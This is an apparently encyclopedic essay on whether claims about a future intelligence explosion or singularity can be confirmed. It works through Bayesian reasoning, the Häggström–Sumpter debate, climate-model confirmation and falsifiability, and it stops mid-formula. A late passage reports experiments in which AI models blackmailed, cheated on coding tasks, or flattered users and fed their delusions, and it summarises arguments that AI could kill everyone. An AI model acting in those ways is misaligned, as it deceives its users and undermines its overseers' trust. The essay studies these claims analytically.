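# Whether Claims About a Future Singularity Can Be Well Confirmed

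## The claim, the demand for evidence and the apparent contradiction

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which machine intelligence grows so fast, and so far, that human history breaks with its past. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a survey of the debate for policy makers, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) traces the modern sense of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann and credits the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil with popularizing it.

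Some people who expect a singularity also tell their readers to believe only what good evidence supports. Critics doubt that anyone can consistently hold both positions, since nobody has observed a singularity. Whether the positions are compatible depends on what can count as evidence for a future event, and on how much evidence a person needs before believing in the event or acting on the possibility.

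### What the hypothesis claims

Most accounts of a future singularity go back to a passage by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966, often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

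The passage is an argument from a definition and contains no empirical evidence. If somebody builds a machine that outdoes every human designer, then that machine can design a better one than humans could. It does not follow that each improvement leads to another of similar size, or that the improvements arrive quickly. Good writes "unquestionably" here instead of giving evidence. The definition also gives no reason to think that somebody will build the first machine. For that, Good relied on a forecast, which Vinge (1993) quotes along with the definition in *Technological Singularity*, that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not, which counts against Good's timing but leaves open what would happen if such a machine existed.

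Later authors disagree about when the singularity would come, how long it would last and what would cause it, but Eden finds that the careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Authors differ on which quantity accelerates. Good chose intelligence, Kurzweil chose the number of computations per second that a dollar buys, and the economist Robin Hanson chose the growth of the economy. The discontinuity is a turning point after which human affairs cannot go on as before. Eden compares it to the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. Superintelligence means minds so far above the human range that IQ tests and similar measures lose their meaning. Eden and colleagues left superintelligence out of their 2013 definition because they took it to be implied. This is why a shorter definition is also in use, which includes only a quantity,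 its accelerating growth and a discontinuity that the growth causes.

Evidence for one part of the formula does not necessarily support the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and even expects superintelligence, but he denies the discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, the step to superintelligence would matter no more than the earlier appearances of complex systems. Eden calls this objection powerful. Rising computing power does not favor either Chaisson's view or Kurzweil's, because both expect it.

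Eden separates scenarios in which machines become superintelligent from scenarios in which humans enhance themselves. In the machine version, an intelligence explosion happens when AI systems improve AI systems, with each round making the next faster or larger, until the systems far exceed human ability. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this will happen and will break the continuity of human history.

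The singularity hypothesis is often discussed alongside a weaker claim, that AI will be transformative. Transformative AI changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, with or without an intelligence explosion. If AI took over most office work during forty years of steady progress, with human engineers directing each step, it would be transformative, but there would be no singularity. Since an intelligence explosion that broke the continuity of history would also transform society, the singularity hypothesis cannot be more probable than the weaker claim. An observation that strongly supports transformative AI may also provide little support for the singularity hypothesis.

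### The advocate's demand for evidence

Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on rationality, headed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on making superhuman AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser (2013) explains why he came to expect an intelligence explosion. The short book is useful here because it contains both the demand for evidence and the prediction. Several of the early chapters are about how to reason, and "Intelligence Explosion" is the thirteenth of fifteen. The prediction appears at the top, without a hedge: "Sometime this century, machines will surpass human levels of intelligence and ability."

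Muehlhauser had been an evangelical Christian and then ran a popular atheist blog. In the opening chapter, *My Own Story*, he recalls discovering that he could feel strongly confident of things he had no evidence for. The next chapter, *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, begins with the familiar sceptical maxims that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that claims should be specific and falsifiable. He approves of these but thinks them too loose, a "grab bag" of rules of thumb, and wants to replace them with the stricter standards of logic, probability theory and decision theory.

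In *The Laws of Thought* he explains the tighter standard. A probability measures how likely a proposition is to be true, given what else a person believes. Anyone who does not revise probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the rule for taking account of new information, breaks the laws of probability. He rejects frequentism, the view that a probability is the proportion of times an event would occur in a long run of repeated experiments. He complains that frequentist methods can give two answers to the same question and that they depend on imaginary experiments. His rejection of frequentism matters for the singularity because it is hard to see what the long-run proportion could be for an event that happens at most once, whereas any claim can be given a degree of belief.

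Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute and was its leading theorist, put the demand more severely in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He compared Bayes' theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. Anyone who holds a well-calibrated belief at 99%, he argued, must have combined good enough starting probabilities with strong enough evidence, and he said of this requirement, "That's not a normative demand, it's a law."

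Muehlhauser's support for the explosion is unusual by these standards. In the thirteenth chapter he points out that humans share 99% of their coding DNA with chimpanzees, yet developed farming, writing and space travel. He adds that a programmer can make innovations in a day that evolution could not have found in billions of years. He concludes that once machines can rewrite their own algorithms, "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not". The one self-modifying machine in the chapter is Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that altered its own rules, improved a little, and then stalled. Muehlhauser quotes an explanation that it was far too weak to keep improving itself. This may well be right, but the one observed case is still a case of stalling.

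Muehlhauser's account of his own conversion raises the same difficulty. When he first read Good's paragraph, on the group blog Less Wrong, it struck him as "clearly true". He spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely, so long as scientific progress continued. Good's paragraph contains no observations, and Muehlhauser does not treat it as new data. He says it made him notice what his existing beliefs implied. People do overlook the consequences of what they believe, so this is a legitimate way to change one's mind. But the conclusion then depends entirely on those existing beliefs, and a week is a short time to check them.

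### How evidence moves a probability

Evidence, in the sense that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky have in mind, is any observation that is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. The prior probability is how probable the claim is before one counts that observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Readers of Less Wrong can look up the theorem that joins them in the site's *R A Z Glossary*. For a claim H and evidence E it runs:

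P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H|E) is the probability of the claim given the evidence. Write the same equation for "not H" and divide the first by the second. The awkward term P(E) cancels, and what remains is easy to use:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a mechanic knows that one car in a hundred of a certain model has a cracked engine block, and that white smoke from the exhaust is 20 times as likely when the block is cracked. A car of this model arrives trailing white smoke. The prior probability of a crack is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of 20/119, about 17%. The smoke is good evidence of a crack, but the block is probably still sound. A second, independent sign of the same strength would bring the odds to 400 to 99, or about 80%.

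Someone who started with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would reach only about 4% after both signs, and would need four such signs to pass 90%. People can therefore still disagree about a claim after seeing a fair amount of the same evidence, so "well confirmed" needs a demanding definition. A claim is well confirmed when enough tested evidence supports it that informed people with different starting views should accept it. The same arithmetic quantifies Yudkowsky's law, since moving from 1% to 99% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801.

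### A donor's question

In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, who posted on Less Wrong as XiXiDu, asked supporters of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) for their evidence. He had given the institute money himself. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Kruel (2010) wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning but could not judge how much credence it deserved. The estimates seemed to support one another, but he thought a coherent set of inferences without support was what Germans call a castle in the air. "Where is the data on which you base those estimations?" he asked. No third party had examined the framework and there was no peer review, yet people were donating considerable sums.

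The thread ran to more than 500 comments. Yudkowsky first asked whether Kruel had done the reading, then apologised for misjudging him after learning that Kruel was a donor. When another commenter restated the questions more clearly, Yudkowsky answered by asking, "What kind of evidence would you want aside from a demonstrated Singularity?" He also asked what else the critics could want, if they did not insist on that proof, besides straight-line extrapolation from generalisations that evidence already supported. Kruel replied that he was looking for the evidence in "supported by evidence", and asked what observation could surprise someone who held the belief. His request was fair by the institute's own rules, because under Bayes' theorem an observation can raise a probability only if failing to make that observation would lower it.

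One participant asked Yudkowsky whether every link in his long chain of reasoning was so nearly certain that their combined probability stayed near 1. The worry is reasonable, since ten independent links at 90% each leave about 35%. Yudkowsky answered that the positive case was short and that the long arguments only cleared away mistakes. His case for fast AI, for instance, was that most possible artificial minds would not happen to run at human speed. Kruel had asked for data, but this is a claim about what prior is reasonable.

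Others did offer data. One commenter cited chess ratings of 3265 for the program Rybka, 2851 for the former world champion Garry Kasparov and about 2500 for a new grandmaster. Rybka was thus further above Kasparov than Kasparov was above the grandmaster. These ratings show that machines can pass the best humans at a narrow task, but they are weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because strong chess programs are about as likely whether self-improvement soon stalls or keeps accelerating.

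One defender of the institute conceded in reply that nobody can have the robust confidence of experimental science about the far future, but argued that people who insist on it will end up ignoring the far future however much it matters. He recommended weighing whatever probability one has against the stakes. Yudkowsky similarly advised donors to discount each benefit by the probability that the claims behind it are true, then give where the expected return is highest. Neither man claimed that the singularity was well confirmed.

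### The charge as an argument

The critics' complaint can be set out in four steps.

1. Accept only well-confirmed claims.
2. A claim about an event is well confirmed only if somebody has observed that event, or one of its kind.
3. Nobody has observed a singularity, or an event of its kind.
4. So whoever keeps to step 1 cannot accept the singularity hypothesis.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an advocate has to reject one of them. Step 3 is hard to reject. Muehlhauser himself holds that the past contains no such feedback loop, and rejecting the step would require a notion of "kind" so broad that it puts the rise of humans among the apes in the same class as an intelligence explosion.

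Bayes' theorem, however, does not require the observed event demanded in step 2, and the mechanic reaches 17% without seeing the crack. But the mechanic's two numbers, the one car in a hundred and the factor of 20, came from earlier engines that somebody had opened up, and no such record exists for singularities. An advocate who rejects the demand has to explain where else the numbers come from. The applied mathematician David Sumpter makes this charge in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (2013), where he uses Bayes' theorem to argue from Muehlhauser's early chapters against his later ones.

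The word "accept" in step 1 is also in dispute. It may mean treating a claim as established, or it may mean giving the claim any weight at all. Muehlhauser's *The Laws of Thought* has an example that shows the difference. A parent considers sending a young daughter across a freeway to buy ice cream, with a 60% chance of getting the ice cream (worth 40 units) and a 5% chance that a car kills her (a loss of 274,000). The expected value is 24 − 13,700 = −13,676, so the parent doesn't send her. The 5% chance is enough to decide against the trip, without the parent treating her death as established.

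If accepting a claim means treating it as established, an advocate can grant the whole argument, give the singularity a 17% probability and still prepare for it. If it means giving the claim any weight, step 1 is far stricter than anything Muehlhauser or Yudkowsky asked of their readers, so they don't contradict themselves by violating it. Neither reading helps defend Muehlhauser's opening sentence, which says that machines *will* surpass humans this century. Someone who initially gave that claim a 1% probability would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of nearly 1,900 to reach even 95%, and the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the case for the singularity hypothesis falls well short of what so strong a claim requires.

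## Whether an event can be confirmed before it happens

Step 2 of the critics' argument implies that no event can be confirmed until somebody has observed it or another of its kind. The mathematicians Olle Häggström and David Sumpter argued over this for most of a week in October 2013. Häggström, a Swedish statistician who writes about risks to humanity, published Sumpter's attack on the idea of an intelligence explosion on his blog. He replied the next day in *No nonsense* (2013), and they continued the argument in the comments.

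### The chariot and the acid bath

Sumpter objected that the arguments in Muehlhauser's book, and in the articles he had browsed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had no connection to data, though he did not dispute their logic. He gave the example of someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time. The onlooker imagines that magic will replace the horses and that chariots will fly and drop bombs that can wipe out whole cities. His neighbours call this nonsense and send him back to the harvest, where he works out that a four-wheeled chariot could carry the crops.

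Sumpter sides with the neighbours even though the onlooker's forecast of the twentieth century came true. One passing chariot is a reason to expect wagons, but not bombers. Given what anyone then knew, the probability of bombers was very low, and the forecast came true by luck. Sumpter calls a model of the future "nonsense" if existing data do not make it reliable, whether or not it later turns out to be true. Scientists, he says, build a model, test its predictions against data, revise it and repeat. He thinks they can do this for the question of whether a person-sized robot will stay upright in a light wind, but not for an intelligence explosion.

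Häggström said he was agnostic about whether an explosion was likely, and wanted only to show that Sumpter's argument failed. He accepted the loop as a fair description of science. But he replied that people who think about the explosion do use data, including the measured growth of computer hardware, the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once, and research on the biases of human reasoning. None of these implies an explosion by itself, and nobody in 2013 could directly test the claim that one is likely around 2100. Climate scientists can't directly test their claims about the distant future either. They use models to derive those claims from things they can test now, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the way water vapour amplifies warming.

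Häggström's other example is the claim that a newborn immersed from head to toe in fuming nitric acid for 30 minutes will not survive. As far as he knew, nobody had ever tested this, but the evidence for it is overwhelming because it follows from well-established chemistry and physiology. He did not claim that the evidence for an intelligence explosion was this strong, and he conceded that even the climate claims stood on "incomparably firmer ground" than the explosion did.

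Häggström also took Sumpter to be arguing that an explosion must be very improbable because it is much harder to bring about than a steady robot. Häggström had entered the Gothenburg half marathon 16 times and finished every time. Running 21,097.5 metres is many times harder than running the first 500, yet he put his chance of finishing the next race at about 0.97 and his chance of completing the first 500 metres at about 0.995. We can therefore infer little about an event's probability from its difficulty alone.

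Sumpter answered that he had never called the explosion unlikely and had written that he did not know whether it would happen. He said the example about running worked because people have a model of how runners perform and have tested it on Häggström and many others. He did not know where to start with a model of the explosion. He could base one on bio-engineering, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) or the programs that had recently learned to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but each model would have many parameters that nobody could estimate. That left him with "a whole host of plausible models", only some of which lead to an explosion.

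A stronger objection than the chariot is that models can fit the present data equally well and still disagree about whether an explosion will happen. Suppose there are ten such models, all equally probable at the outset, and four end in an explosion. The probability of an explosion is then 40% both before and after considering the data, because the data have a likelihood ratio of 1. If someone else's list of ten had two explosive models or seven, the probability would be 20% or 70%, and the same data would not change it. The objection is therefore a reason to think that any such figure depends on who chose the models, but not a reason to think an explosion improbable.

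By Friday, Häggström and Sumpter agreed on more than their titles suggested. Neither claimed to know that an intelligence explosion was improbable, and they accepted that no data conclusively showed one to be possible or likely. They also agreed that they should ask for data that could inform a model. Sumpter did not dispute Häggström's statement that work on the subject was not automatically unscientific, but he still called the explosion "nonsense" and, for the present, unscientific. He explained that he was applying a threshold of empirical support, like the one a funder needs when money is short.

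Sumpter and Häggström continued to disagree about how much theory a given amount of data can support. Sumpter told readers to compare how much of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* is data with how much data they could find in an article on the intelligence explosion. Häggström was willing to accept a higher proportion of deduction because the question mattered so much. A question's importance is a good reason to study it, but it does not make any particular answer more probable. Sumpter also advised anyone who doubted him to visit a machine learning conference and see a field "in crisis at its lack of progress", but the field's progress since 2013 has refuted that claim.

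### What indirect confirmation needs

The acid bath example refutes the strict form of step 2. Even if a defender widens "kind" to include the acid burns people have already seen, the confidence comes from what chemists and doctors know about acid and tissue, not from an earlier case in which somebody immersed a child. This is indirect confirmation, the support a claim gets from tested claims that imply it or make it probable.

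Confirming a claim about an unobserved event requires tested parts, a tested way of combining them, and conditions not too far from those of the tests. The acid case meets all three requirements, but not every case does. Tests have shown that the acid destroys tissue and that nobody survives without skin and lungs. These facts are simple to combine because neither could cancel the other. The conditions are also ordinary, with the same acid and the same kind of human body as in the tests.

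Engineers can build up this kind of support over time. A commenter on Häggström's blog noted that somebody in 1919 could have dismissed a flight to the Moon because the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had trouble making a rocket fly straight for ten metres. The dismissal would have been wrong, but there was also little evidence then for a confident forecast of a landing. By July 1969, before the first landing, astronauts had orbited the Moon and flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of its surface. Step 2 would still have ruled the claim out because nobody had landed, but engineers had successfully tested most of what a landing required.

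Climate projections are a harder case than acid, because scientists have to combine many processes and apply the result to a climate nobody has seen. Wendy Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, argues that a match between a model's output and past observations may confirm that the model is good enough for a particular purpose, but does not confirm the model itself, since every climate model is wrong somewhere. Scientists could reasonably trust a model's figure for global temperature in 2100 and distrust its figure for rainfall.

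Even this modest kind of confirmation is difficult, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* recounts. Joel Katzav doubts that anyone can usually tell which matches with past data would show a model to be adequate, and holds that models can at best establish a range of possible futures. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that in a large model nobody can trace a success or failure to one component. Modellers have responded by running the modules for atmosphere, ocean and ice separately and together and comparing the results. They also set some parameters by fitting them to observations, and critics call citing those same observations as support for the model double-counting. Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl defend the practice on Bayesian grounds, but agree that nobody may use the same data both to set a prior probability and to raise it.

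The most serious problem is that the predicted conditions are far from any that have been tested. High emissions would take the climate well outside any state on record. A model tuned to a world with a frozen Arctic Ocean is not guaranteed to work once the ice has melted, so a good match with the past is only a limited guide. Scientists nevertheless trust the projected rise in global temperature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this mainly to their physical understanding of the greenhouse effect, which is consistent with the models, and much less to the models' output. Scientists have less trust in more specific claims. A British programme projected, with probability 0.5, that summer rainfall in central London would fall by 20–30% by 2080 under medium emissions, and philosophers still dispute whether such a figure should be relied on at all.

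Climate scientists also lower their stated confidence to allow for what they have not tested. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has estimated that greenhouse gases contributed 1.0–2.0°C of warming since the late nineteenth century. According to Parker's *Climate Science* (2024), the panel took three studies that used different methods and data, and found the smallest range that covered the 5–95% range of each. It then gave that range a probability of only 66% or more. The panel also gives a probability of at least 66% to a range of projected global temperatures that contains 90% of model results.

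### What the intelligence explosion lacks

Some parts of the case for an explosion can be measured, such as how fast hardware improves and how well AI systems perform research tasks, but nobody has tested how the parts combine. Climate warming has a feedback similar to self-improvement, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Physicists can measure how much more vapour a degree of warming brings and put that number into a model. For AI, the corresponding number is how large an improvement each improvement makes possible. Häggström called this number, *k*, a key part of the problem and, following Yudkowsky, asked whether it is below 1 or far above it. If *k* = 0.5, each round yields half as much as the one before, so a first gain of 1 unit leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds 2. If *k* = 2, ten rounds add up to 1,023 units. The observations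 Häggström listed are consistent with *k* being either below 1 or far above it.

The value of *k* is a bridging assumption, an untested step from existing measurements to the future event. A few measurements of *k* at today's level of AI ability would not establish its value at that event, just as records of a frozen Arctic do not establish what happens without ice. People still direct AI research and do part of it. The claim is about a time when they do neither and the systems are far more capable than any researcher, and *k* could change before then.

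An intelligence explosion also has alternatives that the evidence has not ruled out. In her later book, Parker applies a theory of evidence by the philosopher Julian Reiss, who grades a hypothesis by how many alternatives the data have eliminated. "Weak warrant" requires data that fit the hypothesis and rule out some of its alternatives. "Strong warrant" requires the data to rule out every alternative that has support of its own, and some that do not. Parker finds at least strong warrant for the claim that humans caused more than half of the warming since 1950, because the pattern of warming fits that claim and does not fit the sun, volcanoes or natural fluctuation as the main cause. That claim is easier to confirm because it is about the past, but the evidence for an explosion still does much less to eliminate alternatives. These include steady progress under human direction, an early stall,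 and a burst of growth that ends well short of superintelligence. Rising computing power, the first item on Häggström's list, fits them all and therefore eliminates none. Nobody has eliminated the alternatives in Sumpter's "host of plausible models" either.

Trying to fill the gap by experiment could be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that people should not test the hypothesis that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone unless they are already confident it is false, and that even less direct experiments usually require somebody to build powerful AI first. The paper therefore recommends looking for theoretical models. In the acid bath case, chemists could safely test everything that mattered on something other than a child. Nobody has an equally safe substitute for a machine more capable than its makers, so a theoretical model of one would still rest on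 a bridging assumption.

Step 2 is therefore false, but replacing it with the correct requirement does not make the singularity hypothesis well confirmed. It does give advocates a requirement they can try to meet, which step 2 did not.

### Evidence that no court or laboratory would accept

Even if this claim is unscientific, as Sumpter said, there may still be good evidence for it. Yudkowsky's *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007) distinguishes three kinds of evidence. If a police commissioner tells a friend in confidence who runs organised crime in their city, the friend would be foolhardy to insult the man named. A commissioner is much more likely to say such a thing if it is true than if it is false, so the remark is strong evidence in the Bayesian sense, which Yudkowsky calls rational evidence.

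Courts will not jail a man just because a police commissioner says he is a crime boss. Yudkowsky argues that if they did, the power would attract corruption, and the police would end up locking away fewer crime bosses and more innocent people. Judges therefore admit only certain kinds of rational evidence, such as what the commissioner himself saw on a particular night. Scientists restrict themselves to generalisations that anyone can check by experiment. When Yudkowsky writes that he is wearing white socks, readers have good reason to believe him, and he could swear to it in court, but no experiment would let them verify it.

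Writing on 18 August 2007, he then asks whether a rational person may believe that the sun will rise on 18 September. He answers yes, and adds that this belief is an extrapolation from generalisations about the Solar System that anyone can test. He is reluctant to call the prediction itself a scientific belief, since scientists run experiments because an accepted theory may fail in a new setting. He offered Kruel this kind of extrapolation in place of a demonstrated singularity. The sunrise meets every condition for indirect confirmation. To confirm the explosion in the same way, we would need a law that relates a system's ability to the improvements it can make, and there is no such law yet.

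The distinction shows that an unscientific claim can still have evidence behind it. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky said that the cry "That isn't science!" had done more harm than good, because people mistake a social standard for an objective one. But counting more kinds of evidence does not make any of it stronger. The commissioner's word carries weight because commissioners see police files. One reader of *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* commented that people need scientific evidence from a speaker they distrust but can accept rational evidence from one they trust. Much rational evidence cannot make a claim well confirmed because it depends on this trust. An advocate may have good private grounds for giving the explosion a sizeable probability without giving a stranger any reason to adopt the same figure.

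### When missing evidence counts against a claim

In February 2010, half a year before Kruel's questions, Yudkowsky had argued that a doubter may demand arguments but may not insist on one particular proof that nobody could yet supply. His main example was a creationist who rejects evolution because no one has filmed apes turning into humans. If people owned a camera that could look into the past, the lack of a film would be powerful evidence against evolution. They own no such camera, and so:

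P(film | evolution, no camera) = P(film | no evolution, no camera) = 0

A film of evolution would be missing whether or not evolution happened, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the probability of evolution. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to defend cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Its supporters never claimed that present technology could do this, so it is unfair to demand a revived patient from them. He also applied the reasoning to people who want to see a complete human-level AI before they will agree that its safety is worth working on.

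The rule behind Kruel's request, that an observation can raise a probability only if its absence would lower it, seems to contradict Yudkowsky. As a post on Econlib illustrates the rule, not noticing a friend in a room is evidence that he is not there. Both points hold, because the size of the effect varies. Let *d* be the chance that a claim, if true, would have produced the evidence by now, and suppose for simplicity that the evidence never appears if the claim is false. Then:

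likelihood ratio of the missing evidence = P(none yet | true) / P(none yet | false) = 1 − *d*

If the friend is in a small room, an observer has a 95% chance of noticing him (*d* = 0.95), so failing to see him divides the odds that he is there by 20. In a full stadium, *d* might be 0.01, and failing to see him barely changes those odds. For the creationist's film, *d* is 0, so its absence is not evidence against the claim. Missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that we would expect to have it by now if the claim were true.

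*d* also depends on whether anyone looked. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* points out that "there is no evidence of Bigfoot" can mean either that explorers searched and found nothing or that nobody searched. Yudkowsky writes in an essay on the site Read the Sequences that if nobody has run a definite test, the scientific verdict is "Not proven", and that treating this as a rejection goes beyond science. The lack of proof is strong evidence against a claim only if the experiment would have been easy to do.

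The rule can be applied to forecasts of the singularity. Suppose that somebody in 1965 gave even odds to an intelligence explosion within a hundred years, and thought that, if it came, each of those years was equally likely. If the claim were true, the probability of an explosion by the end of 2026 would be 0.61. The absence of an explosion by then therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.39, which lowers the odds from 1 to 0.39 and the probability from 50% to 28%. Sixty-one years without an explosion are fairly strong evidence against that forecast, but no evidence against one that rules out an explosion before 2050.

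The demand for a demonstrated singularity is unfair to most advocates, and Yudkowsky was right to refuse it. But a critic may fairly ask for any evidence that should already exist if the advocate's own version is true. Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its own rules, stalled in the 1980s. This counts against an advocate who thinks self-improvement is so easy that even a weak program with that ability would take off, but it hardly matters if he thinks only very capable systems will. The AI pioneer John McCarthy seems to have had in mind a critic who ignores this difference when he complained that the other person's statements amounted to saying that if AI is possible, it should be easy.

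If the evidence before 2050 would be the same whether the second advocate's claim was true or false, nothing that happens before then can lower its probability, but nothing can raise it either. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the lack of a film of evolution does not count against the theory, but biologists do not rely on that rule, because they have evidence from fossils and genes.

### Falsifiability

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described the belief that AI may wipe out humanity as an apocalyptic cult and called its position "non-scientific". He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would recognise that danger was near. He reported that the only answer he got was that nobody can prove it won't happen, which he rightly did not accept as evidence. He was writing about extinction,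 which could happen without an intelligence explosion, but the same questions apply to the explosion.

Andreessen's test goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no finite search can refute "there is a black swan somewhere". "An intelligence explosion will happen some day" can't be refuted either, since believers can always wait another year. Adding a date makes such a claim falsifiable. Muehlhauser's sentence about machines surpassing humans "this century" would be refuted if 2100 arrived without such machines, and Good's forecast for the twentieth century has already failed. Popper was milder than Sumpter, because he did not regard unfalsifiable statements as meaningless.

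A test in 2100 is of little use to people who must decide what to do now. Advocates reply that their theories also make predictions about intermediate stages, which can fail much sooner. If an intelligence explosion is coming, AI systems should first take over a growing share of AI research, and progress should not slow down as they do. If such systems came to do nearly all of the work and improvements still arrived more and more slowly, advocates should considerably lower the probability they assign to an explosion. The reply works only if advocates name such results in advance and say how much each would lower that probability.

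*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reviews a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by present methods will acquire alien preferences and kill everyone once they are strong enough. The reviewers say it would be unreasonable to ask for an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead for testable predictions about earlier systems, which they doubt the theory yields, and say that without them it is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three reviewers founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They say at the start that their critics accuse them of destroying the world.

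The book's online appendix lists evidence from existing systems, including blackmail by one model in an experiment, cheating on coding tasks by another, and chatbots that flatter their users or feed their delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human behaviours, which support a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. This is an argument about likelihood ratios, and it conflicts with their title, because evidence can count against a theory only if the theory is open to evidence. Their real complaint is about the conduct of Yudkowsky and Soares, who they say did not foresee language models that would be easy to make friendly, and have since maintained that their theory always allowed for them.

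One commenter answered that some dangerous behaviour should not be expected until systems become very capable, so its absence today is little evidence that it won't appear later. By the test for missing evidence, he is right if there is an independent reason to expect the delay. But an advocate who relies on this argument cannot also cite the good or bad behaviour of present systems as support for his view, unless he explains why that behaviour is informative when the absence of dangerous behaviour is not.

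Intermediate predictions also matter because the two sides mostly agree about the present. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews with scientists and technologists on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They compared 9,182 pairs of opposed conclusions by different speakers and judged 82% of the pairs contradictory. The speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the state of the technology but not about how fast abilities will grow or whether people could recover from a failure. The sample is only one podcast's guests, but the pattern is the one Sumpter described, in which several models fit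 the same data. A new observation can help settle the dispute only if the two sides expected different results.

The claim that no intelligence explosion will ever happen has to meet the same standard. It too is about something nobody has observed, since nobody has watched AI research run its full course. A single explosion would refute it, so it passes Popper's test, but that doesn't make it probable. Andreessen writes that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. This is a confident claim about every machine anyone will ever build, and he doesn't say what would make him withdraw it.

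In a comment on Häggström's post, a reader called Emil argued that since world population and the human life span cannot grow exponentially for ever, there is no reason to expect computation and intelligence to do so. Häggström agreed that growth must flatten out at some point but replied that nobody knew whether the ceiling was above or below superintelligence. Emil can conclude that there will be no explosion only if he assumes the ceiling is low, which is also a bridging assumption.

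However, the denial is true if people never build the first machine, if they build it and it soon stalls, or if it improves slowly enough for society to keep up, whereas the explosion requires one particular course of events. This is a reason to give the explosion the lower prior probability, though not a negligible one. Häggström warned that a probability may be very hard to estimate without being small. A critic who holds to step 2 has to conclude, as Sumpter did, "I don't know".

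## Extending measured trends into the future

Advocates of the singularity hypothesis who want empirical evidence most often turn to trends. They take a quantity that has grown steadily for years and extend the trend to a level at which an intelligence explosion seems likely. They assume that they have fitted the right curve, that the causes of the growth will persist, and that reaching that level will bring about the explosion. The last is a bridging assumption, which more data on the trend cannot test.

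### Exponential growth and S-curves

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. This is exponential growth, in which each period multiplies the quantity by the same factor. An S-curve starts in the same way, but its growth slows as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, its value after *t* years is:

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^−*t*)

| Year | Doubling for ever | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
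|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,857 |

If measurements are accurate to within about 10%, an observer can't distinguish the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 from endless doubling before year 7. By year 10 the difference is obvious, and the observer can rule out that ceiling. But they still can't rule out a ceiling of a million, because that curve is only 0.1% below the exponential at year 10.

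A forecast for year 11 is still fairly safe, since endless doubling gives 2,048 and the higher S-curve gives 2,044. The two forecasts differ by a factor of two for year 20 and by a factor of about a thousand for year 30. The same data can therefore support a short extrapolation well but give almost no support to a long one.

### Infinite population in 2026

The best-known extrapolation to a singularity had nothing to do with computers. Working at the University of Illinois, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They considered an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, because crowded animals compete and their numbers grow more slowly. They set it aside for humans. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at mastering its environment and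 might grow faster still. If the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, the result is:

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

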